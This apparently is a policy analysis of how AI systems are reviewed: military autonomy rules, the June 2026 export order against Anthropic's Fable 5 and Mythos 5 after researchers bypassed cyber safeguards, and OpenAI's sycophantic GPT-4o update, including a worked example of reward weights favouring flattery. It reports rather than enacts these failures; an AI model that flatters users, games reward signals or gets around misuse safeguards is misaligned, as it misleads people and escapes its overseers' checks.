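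The September decision undermined Microsoft's finding that the ministry had kept to the terms. It did not contradict the finding about targeting, because it concerned surveillance. Microsoft had promised its customers privacy and did not read the unit's files in either review. The journalists had sources and documents from outside the company, and Smith thanked the *Guardian* for information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself.

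An invented example shows how little the May finding could have proved. Suppose that the chance of a serious breach was 50 percent before the review, and that a review of this kind would detect one breach in five. The probability of a breach after the review finds nothing is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.4 / 0.9 = 44%

The review lowers the probability by only six percentage points. A review that detected four out of five breaches would have lowered it to 17 percent.

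The penalty also had limited effect. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre soon after the August story. A supplier that withdraws a service can't make the customer delete what it has collected, and large military customers can usually find another cloud provider.

### The European exemption and Article 36

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so a model that a company sells to hospitals as well as armies remains subject to the civilian rules, and a military system comes under the Act if the police start using it.

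The act's two reasons are that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is the more suitable framework for regulating lethal force. The second reason is less convincing because international law provides no regulator and mostly relies on each state to check itself.

The main provision on weapons reviews is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Its lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They consider the weapon's normal, expected use and do not have to foresee every misuse.

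Lawyers can review a bomb using its accuracy and blast radius. An autonomous weapon's ability to distinguish a soldier from a farmer also depends on its software, the weather, the surroundings and enemy deception. The legal conclusion is therefore only as reliable as the tests behind it, and one that is correct for a desert may be wrong for a town.

Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* describes a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. According to a *New York Times* investigation, operators directed the drone towards the station and the drone's software then selected the target, apparently the propane tanks. Russia is a party to the protocol, but Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, name who conducts them or admit an outside inspector, so other countries can't tell whether Russian lawyers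 examined the software.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel is not a party. Under its own policies, the US military reviews the legality of its weapons and adds a special review for autonomous ones.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone sent to destroy a particular formation of enemy tanks would therefore be semi-autonomous, but one sent to destroy any tank of a certain model in a district would be autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

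Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before it is fielded (made available for operations). Two of the officials are the same both times.

| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
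| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Demonstrations show that the system, training and doctrine allow it |
| Failures | The design makes failures less likely and less harmful | The protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in the environment, data and use |
| Tests | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | The tests have assessed reliability and shown that engineers can quickly reprogram the system |
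| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

Each official has a veto, because the directive requires all three approvals. But the officials are not fully independent, since they all work for the same defense secretary and see much of the same evidence.

The criteria are closer to a use-based review than to a capability threshold. Officials have to consider the weapon's mission, surroundings, targets and likely enemy countermeasures. A substantial change in any of these, or in the algorithms, requires new approval. This rule suits a missile better than a language model, which its developer may replace within weeks. If a weapon used such a model, someone would have to judge whether each replacement was a substantial change.

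The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and it does not define how much human judgment is appropriate. Its aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission, rather than to minimize risk by never firing, but it sets no number for what is acceptable. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and, after later changes, check that safety features still work.

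Several kinds of weapon need no senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking objects, such as incoming missiles;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, as a jammer does.

The directive does not cover mines or cyber capabilities. An autonomous program for breaking into enemy networks would not need the three approvals, although cyber skill is the only capability that the White House checks in its review of frontier models.

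In cases of urgent military need, any official who takes part in these reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver, and the department doesn't have to announce it.

The public doesn't know how often the senior review has taken place. In 2023, Breaking Defense reported on an earlier Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had ever needed the review. The publication inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or every weapon that did had received a waiver. The Pentagon's later statements were more ambiguous, and it has not published a count since. It could publish the annual number of approvals, refusals and waivers without revealing anything about a weapon. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell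 whether the review is strict or whether everybody avoids it.

### NSPM-11 and faster approval

In June 2026 the president ordered changes to both checks. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, required the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised version was public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

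Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, warning that a hasty revision could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked how the department would limit the danger if the new rules sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. An annual review is sensible for a technology that changes this fast, but the memorandum was a plan for speeding up the military's use of AI, and that aim may influence the people revising the directive.

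The memorandum's rules for suppliers largely adopt the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become requirements in government contracts (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

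The rule addresses a legitimate worry that a company, or a hacker inside it, could disable an army's software during a war. But its wording could cover much more. A model trained to refuse certain requests prevents some uses, and a supplier that keeps control of its own safety software, as OpenAI said it would, could block others. If officials read the rule strictly, a supplier can object effectively only before it signs. Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli unit, and under the rule an American supplier could no longer do that to the Pentagon without permission.

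The memorandum also requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and it requires standard testing methods and compliance with privacy laws. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy organisation EPIC dismisses the promises about civil liberties as lip service. That criticism is hard to assess while much of the detail is secret, including an annex that the memorandum classifies in advance. But NSPM-11 clearly drops an earlier list of forbidden uses, which included removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The list was in the guidance accompanying President Biden's 2024 memorandum, and NSPM-11 rescinded both documents.

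The push for speed has gone furthest in defence against drones. In a memorandum of 28 September, Hegseth said that lawyers should generally finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a change creates a new risk. If an official has not answered a request within 30 days, the applicant must tell the secretary's office. (Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports.)

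Many of these weapons probably fall under the exemption for supervised defence, so the legal and safety reviews are the main ones they get. The memorandum is right to count delay as a risk, because a drone can kill people on a base while a defence against it awaits approval. But an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force set up to get these systems into use, while an official who approves one has no equivalent requirement, which makes approval easier in doubtful cases.

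The number of weapons needing review is also likely to grow. Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone projects. It is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The department is asking Congress for purchasing authority and other powers. Unless the revised directive changes the rule, the new command would still need the three approvals for each new kind of autonomous weapon.

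### Decision-support tools

Much military AI supports human decisions and does not fire weapons itself. A decision-support tool may sort through satellite images, rank possible targets or suggest which unit should attack. Officers can then decide to kill people on the basis of its output.

Such a tool can avoid the senior review in two ways. First, Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapons. Second, if officials treated the tool as part of a weapon, the weapon would normally count as semi-autonomous, because the definition expressly includes systems that find possible targets, show them to an operator and rank the selected ones. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior approval as long as the operator selects the targets.

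The rule makes sense if the operator has time to think. Here is an invented example. A tool proposes 40 targets a day, and a team with eight hours can spend 12 minutes on each. Of these proposals, 5 percent are wrong, and the team catches nine in ten of the errors. One mistaken target gets through every five days. A faster version proposes 400 targets a day with the same error rate. The team now has 72 seconds for each and catches only half of the errors:

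| | Slower tool | Faster tool |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per day | 40 | 400 |
| Time for each | 12 minutes | 72 seconds |
| Wrong proposals per day | 2 | 20 |
| Errors that the team misses per day | 0.2 | 10 |

The number of mistaken targets rises fiftyfold, although the tool is no less accurate and a person still approves every target. The directive classifies both the faster and the slower system as semi-autonomous. A company's test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon would not reveal the increase in mistaken targets either.

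*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. In it, the Pentagon expects AI to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it. It envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

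A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions. If so, hardly any current system needs the senior review, which would also explain the missing count. The department's most demanding review would then cover almost none of the AI it uses in choosing whom to attack.

Article 36 might also cover targeting software, because it applies to means and methods of warfare as well as weapons. The treaty doesn't define any of these terms, so governments have a legal basis for reviewing such software but can also avoid a review by classifying it as an administrative tool.

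CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that links the steps from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right, and redefining lethal autonomous weapons to match. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the existing definitions instead. Calling the software a weapon would subject it to the directive's testing rules and to a legal review, but not to the three approvals, because the software would still be semi-autonomous whenever a person clicked on the target. To require those approvals, the department would also have to change the exemption for semi-autonomous systems, perhaps by requiring senior review for any tool that proposes more targets than its operators can properly check.

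Weaker rules currently govern such tools. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memorandum with six tenets of responsible AI, including oversight, verification and continuous monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, asked officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects how they applied the tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the results, which the auditors published in October. The projects included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. Officials on four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment.

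Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are more worrying because they apply to the whole department. In 2023, the division that helps teach staff about the tenets received permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of the positions, and the auditors reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

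## Export rules on military end use and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

An American company may need a licence from the Commerce Department to sell technology to a foreign army. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles products with both civilian and military uses. In June 2026 the department applied its export rules to two AI models that were already on sale, and within hours no customer could use either.

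### How end-use screening works

The bureau's rules, the Export Administration Regulations, rest on a 2018 statute called the Export Control Reform Act. An exporter works through them in roughly this order:

1. Is the item controlled? The Commerce Control List names products that need a licence for some destinations.
2. Where is it going? A listed product may travel freely to one country and need a licence for another.
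3. Who receives it? The government publishes lists of restricted companies and institutions.
4. What will they do with it? Some uses, such as building missiles or chemical weapons, require a licence even if the product is not on the control list.
5. What does the exporter know about the recipient and the use?
6. Does any of these answers make a licence necessary?

For most products, the control list and the destination determine whether an export needs a licence. The end-use rules cover cases such as an ordinary engine part that needs no licence if a farmer buys it but would help an army keep its tanks running.

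Two of these rules, both from the Bureau of Industry and Security, concern armed forces. Section 744.21, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, covers militaries in general. Section 744.22, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, covers their intelligence branches.

| | Section 744.21 | Section 744.22 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela, with stricter rules for Belarus and Russia | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria |
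| Products | Those on a special list; for Belarus and Russia, everything under the regulations | Everything under the regulations |
| Users | Armed forces, national police, most government intelligence services, and anyone whose work supports military equipment | Intelligence and reconnaissance units of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU |
| Licence applications | Officials presume that they will refuse; for Belarus and Russia they refuse nearly everything except some food and medicine | Officials presume that they will refuse |

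Under both sections, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the buyer intends the product, even in part, for such a user or use. The government publishes a list of some military end users. In the countries covered by section 744.21, that list is incomplete, so exporters must find out for themselves whether a buyer is a military end user. In other countries, only the listed names count as military end users.

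Suppose that the hospital contractor in the invented sale is in Canada and that its Chinese owner also supplies China's military intelligence service. If the model isn't on the control list, the seller could probably go ahead without a licence, because the contractor is not an intelligence unit, is not in China and wants the model for hospitals. That would change if the seller learned that the owner planned to share its access with the service. It might also change if the owner were on the published list of military end users, because in September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim rule to restrict companies that are at least half owned by listed military end users.

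### Warning signs and is-informed letters

Because the rules depend on what an exporter knows, an exporter may prefer not to ask questions. To discourage this, the regulations treat an exporter as knowing a fact if it is aware that the fact is highly probable, and they treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as evidence of that awareness. The bureau also expects exporters to act on warning signs, such as a buyer that refuses to explain what a product is for, orders something that doesn't suit its business, or names a freight company as the final destination. The exporter must resolve the doubt before it delivers anything.

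Many of these signs suit shipped goods better than AI. A company that sells access to a model sees an email address, a payment card and a stream of requests. Its warning signs might be a small design studio that asks thousands of questions about power-station software, or hundreds of new accounts that ask nearly identical questions. The company can notice these only if its staff or software examine what customers type.

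In an is-informed letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports because officials see an unacceptable risk that the product will reach a forbidden user. The company then needs the licence whether or not it knew of that risk. The requirement takes effect immediately, and under the bureau's general instructions for these rules, the exporter must stop even a delivery that is already on its way.

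Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The letters are private, but public restrictions often follow. The chip company Nvidia received some in 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. In these cases, a known seller is about to ship a physical product to a known country, so a letter can stop the sale before the product leaves.

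### Published weights and remote access

A developer that publishes a model's weights has no buyer to screen. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that nobody can contain the weights' distribution afterwards. The regulations also exempt software that its maker has widely disseminated, as *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (Harvard Law Review) explains. The rules are therefore loosest for releases that cannot be reversed. A developer might need a licence to send a model's weights to one foreign company but not to publish them for anyone, including foreign armies.

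Remote access raises the opposite problem, because there is a customer but no obvious export. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the customer receives only answers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software over the internet is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law-firm analysis, notes that the opinions are still on the bureau's website and that companies rely on them widely. The opinions make sense for ordinary business software but fit less well when the answer to a request could be a working program for breaking into a network.

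The developer may also be unable to identify the person using its model. Companies build models into sales software, coding tools and agents, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that an export restriction could cover requests made through these products. If a Canadian engineer at an Ohio hospital types a question into such a tool, the developer may see only the account of the company that made the tool. Knowing that the engineer is in Ohio doesn't help, because under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.

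### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Like their 5.1 successors, they were two versions of one model. The public got only Fable 5, the more restricted version. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defence, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). US officials had tested Fable 5 before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the officials had also approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

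Officials then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The two sides give different accounts of the talks that followed. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic says that it had received only verbal evidence and that the weakness was narrow (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

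At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving access to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees in the United States. Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. He did not explain what such users would do with the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report on the letter carried by NewsTimes (2026).

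Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), only about 90 minutes to comply. It switched off both models for everyone. (Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer against the government.)

By Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked officials in a signed letter to lift the restrictions. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked, among other things, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to end the restriction.

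Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which said that appropriate safeguards were in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

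On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he kept the option of reimposing the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

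### A rule about spies and a problem with safeguards

Section 744.22 allows the bureau to require a licence for "specific exports" that might reach military-intelligence users in the named countries. Lutnick applied it to every foreign person, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The same licence requirement covered a lawyer in Toronto, a British researcher at Anthropic and a Russian intelligence officer, and a licence for any of them would have faced a presumption of denial under that section.

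The evidence didn't fit the rule either. Amazon's finding concerned what Fable 5 would do for anyone who prompted it in the right way, and nobody has publicly identified a military-intelligence user who did so. The fix was a classifier that applies to users regardless of nationality. If Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality, it could have obeyed the order by cutting off foreigners without fixing the weakness. American criminals could still have exploited it, and a Russian officer with a stolen American identity could have kept using the model.

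The worry about safeguards is plausibly connected to the worry about spies. An intelligence service is unlikely to open an account in its own name. If Anthropic can't tell who its users are, any foreign account might be a front, and the safeguards are the only remaining obstacle, so a weakness in them makes diversion more likely. The letter of 26 June is consistent with this reasoning, since Mythos 5 became available again first despite having fewer safeguards, and the government knew who would receive it.

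Whether this reasoning justifies such a broad order depends on how many innocent users it affects and how much harm it prevents. Suppose 50 million foreign nationals use a model and 500 of them, or one in 100,000, work for a listed intelligence service. Under the release rule given earlier, blocking them all is worthwhile only if giving one intelligence officer access does about 100,000 times as much harm as taking access away from one ordinary user. That could be true if the model is uniquely good at breaking into power grids, but it is much less likely if the officer can get the same help from another model.

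Anthropic says that in its tests, less capable models found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Chinese intelligence could use despite an American export order. Anthropic had an interest in this result, though more than 80 outside experts supported its position. The comparison also covers only what the researchers had demonstrated. Officials may have feared that somebody would extend the method to more dangerous work. That fear could justify a precautionary order, but officials would need to give it as their reason.

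The government may have had a more suitable rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, from January 2021, which restricts certain activities by Americans in support of military-intelligence users, even when the regulations don't cover the products involved. The bureau might have used it to act against a remote service without first claiming that access to the service is an export. But the rule would have restricted Anthropic's dealings only with military-intelligence users, not with all foreigners, and it would not have made the company improve its safeguards.

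### Whether access is an export

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the order might control: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest to defend as a controlled technology, because anyone who has them can run the model. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The government also had no control on weights ready to use. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 had added certain weights to the control list, but the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it.

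The argument that a model's answers could be controlled relies on the regulations' definition of technology, which includes information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item. Instructions for operating a cyberweapon might qualify. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that the models' answers would help to build. Most answers to foreign users have nothing to do with weapons, so this argument would better support an order to block certain answers than one to block all access.

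Access is the hardest to treat as an export, and Lutnick's order depended on treating it as one. Besides the three advisory opinions, critics can cite a 2016 rule in which the bureau said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, and the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote use. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and Mayer Brown takes it as a sign that the bureau lacks this power today. A pending bill is rather weak evidence, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has. The bureau's own opinions are stronger evidence, because it published them and left them in place while companies relied on them to build businesses.

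The government could reply that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. Distillation may be more practical than such reverse engineering, so the comparison is not decisive. But copying a model takes far more questions than ordinary work does, so a limit on the number of questions would obstruct copying without cutting off a lawyer who asks ten a day.

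*Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Fable 5 might fall under the exemption for widely disseminated software. This objection to the order is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic would struggle to argue both that its customers never received the model and that it had disseminated the model to them.

Besides section 744.22, Lutnick relied on a part of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four House members said the act requires officials to consult other agencies and give public notice before identifying such a technology, and asked whether the department had done so.

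On these arguments, the order was easiest to justify for foreign employees who handled the weights and hardest to justify for foreign customers inside the United States, who received neither the weights nor the source code.

### The government's defence

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order at a House hearing in July. When a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, does this kind of assessment.

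Anthropic's account makes that defence harder to accept. Anthropic says that researchers from the same centre tested Fable 5's safeguards from both before and after the order, and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the original evaluation may have relied on other evidence, or the researchers may have learned something new in the following weeks. The department could clear this up by publishing a summary of the evaluation without describing the weakness.

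Kessler also said that an is-informed letter does not necessarily go through the same review as a licence application, which officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments also examine. Speed is an advantage when attackers may already be using a flaw. Anthropic plans to start countermeasures immediately if someone finds a way around its safeguards that could, for example, be used to devastate a power grid. But Lutnick could have acted just as fast with an order that expired after a week unless he justified extending it. Anthropic would then have known how long it had to wait.

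Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. But the warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that had little to gain from inventing a problem. Officials may have had a real concern and still treated Anthropic more harshly than they would have a company they liked.

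The order led Anthropic to adopt a stricter classifier and make new promises to the government within three weeks. But it was a severe response to what Anthropic calls routine defensive work that other models could also do. The company argues that if officials withdrew every model with a weakness of this kind, developers could hardly release any new models. That argument serves its interests, but Reddie, a researcher at Berkeley, also thinks that no developer can currently make a model impossible to misuse.

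Kessler told the committee that any developer that ignores Executive Order 14409 is now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting its models. The review under that order is voluntary and covers only cyber capability. In effect, he presented a rule about foreign customers as a way to enforce a review of what models can do. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that Lutnick acted before the testing process under the order could have started.

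Two proposals would make the next decision easier to predict. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could publish the technical features that worry it in a temporary category of the control list, where every developer could read them. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to grade weaknesses in safeguards. It would score a weakness by four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
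- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort an attack then needs;
- how easily other people could discover it.

The scale would let officials compare a weakness in Fable 5 with one in a competitor's model, which they have not publicly done. It would need a published score at which the government intervenes, and someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

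Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software with Anthropic's models, sued the government on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It has employees in Canada and said Fable 5 was integral to building and running its product. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company argued, in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. The company asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

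Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case once access returned. No judge decided whether remote access is an export or whether section 744.22 can cover every foreigner. Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). She is right that these questions remain open, and Legion's withdrawal is one reason they do.

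Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also find negotiation faster than a lawsuit. That is probably good advice for a developer, which can offer the government a new classifier or early access to its next model. A customer like Legion has nothing comparable to offer and took no part in the talks. If officials can end an order as soon as the developer makes concessions, they can use the same power again without a court having approved it.

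### Capability-based review and end-use screening compared

Lutnick used end-use screening to address something that reviewers assessing capabilities had missed or judged acceptable. The two kinds of review rely on different evidence and tend to produce different errors.

| | Capability-based review | End-use screening |
|---|---|---|
| Object examined | The model and its safeguards | The recipient, the destination and the intended use |
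| Evidence | Benchmarks, trials with experts, attempts to get past the safeguards | Ownership records, government lists, the buyer's statements, warning signs |
| Timing | Before release and after major changes | Before each sale or delivery; at any time if officials send an is-informed letter |
| Decider | Usually the developer, sometimes with a government's advice or approval | The exporter first, then the Commerce Department if a licence is necessary |
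| Typical false clearance | A model whose dangerous skill the tests fail to bring out | A front company with clean records |
| Typical false alarm | A model with high scores that gives real users little help | An honest foreign customer whom the seller cannot tell from a spy |
| Remedy | Stronger safeguards, fewer features or a delay for everyone | Conditions on a licence, a refusal or the end of one customer's access |

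## When a review checks the wrong risk

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in the company's tests, and users who tried it early had liked it. On 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw it, because ChatGPT was flattering people and agreeing with them when it should not have. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured it.

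Reviewers sometimes look for the right danger but fail to detect it, for example when a model cheats or hides its abilities. More accurate tests can help with that, but they would not have helped with GPT-4o, and they do little about any of the errors in this table.

| Error | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody examines the harm | OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy | A new test |
| Reviewers examine the harm but apply a poor standard | Meta's rules let chatbots have romantic conversations with children | A better standard, and more power for staff who understand the harm |
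| Testers examine the model but not the product | Researchers test a chatbot through a programmers' interface that most users never see | Tests of the finished product |
| Reviewers test capability when the danger lies in the use, or check users when the danger lies in the model | A biology test for a model that will rank military targets; the June 2026 order, which applied a rule about foreign spies to a weakness in safeguards | The other kind of review |

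### Why GPT-4o began to flatter

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the problem to an excessive focus on users' immediate reactions. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed a few days later and describes the training and the review.

To improve a model after its basic training, OpenAI has it answer prompts and scores the answers with several reward signals. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main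 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, a user might ask a model whether a poor business plan is good, and the model could give an honest answer or a flattering one.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the main signal | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Score from user feedback | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Total if feedback counts for 10% | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Total if feedback counts for 30% | 0.61 | 0.62 |

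Raising the weight on users' ratings from the lower value to the higher one makes training favour flattery over honesty, even though neither answer has changed and the main signal still scores the honest one higher. A developer who looked only at users' ratings would think that the model had improved.

### The evidence for release

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. It also ran safety tests, but the ones that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, whereas sycophancy harms people who have no bad intentions. OpenAI did test how the model answered questions about suicide and health. It also had some tests for deception and false statements, but used them mainly to track progress.

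The company then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the winning version, known internally as HH, did well partly because people were more likely to come back to it each day.

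The user trial was misleading as a check on sycophancy. People often enjoy flattery, so sycophancy probably raised the model's score, which OpenAI counted as a reason to launch. OpenAI might have gotten the opposite result if it had asked users a month later whether the model's advice had been good.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. But according to the *Times*, a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

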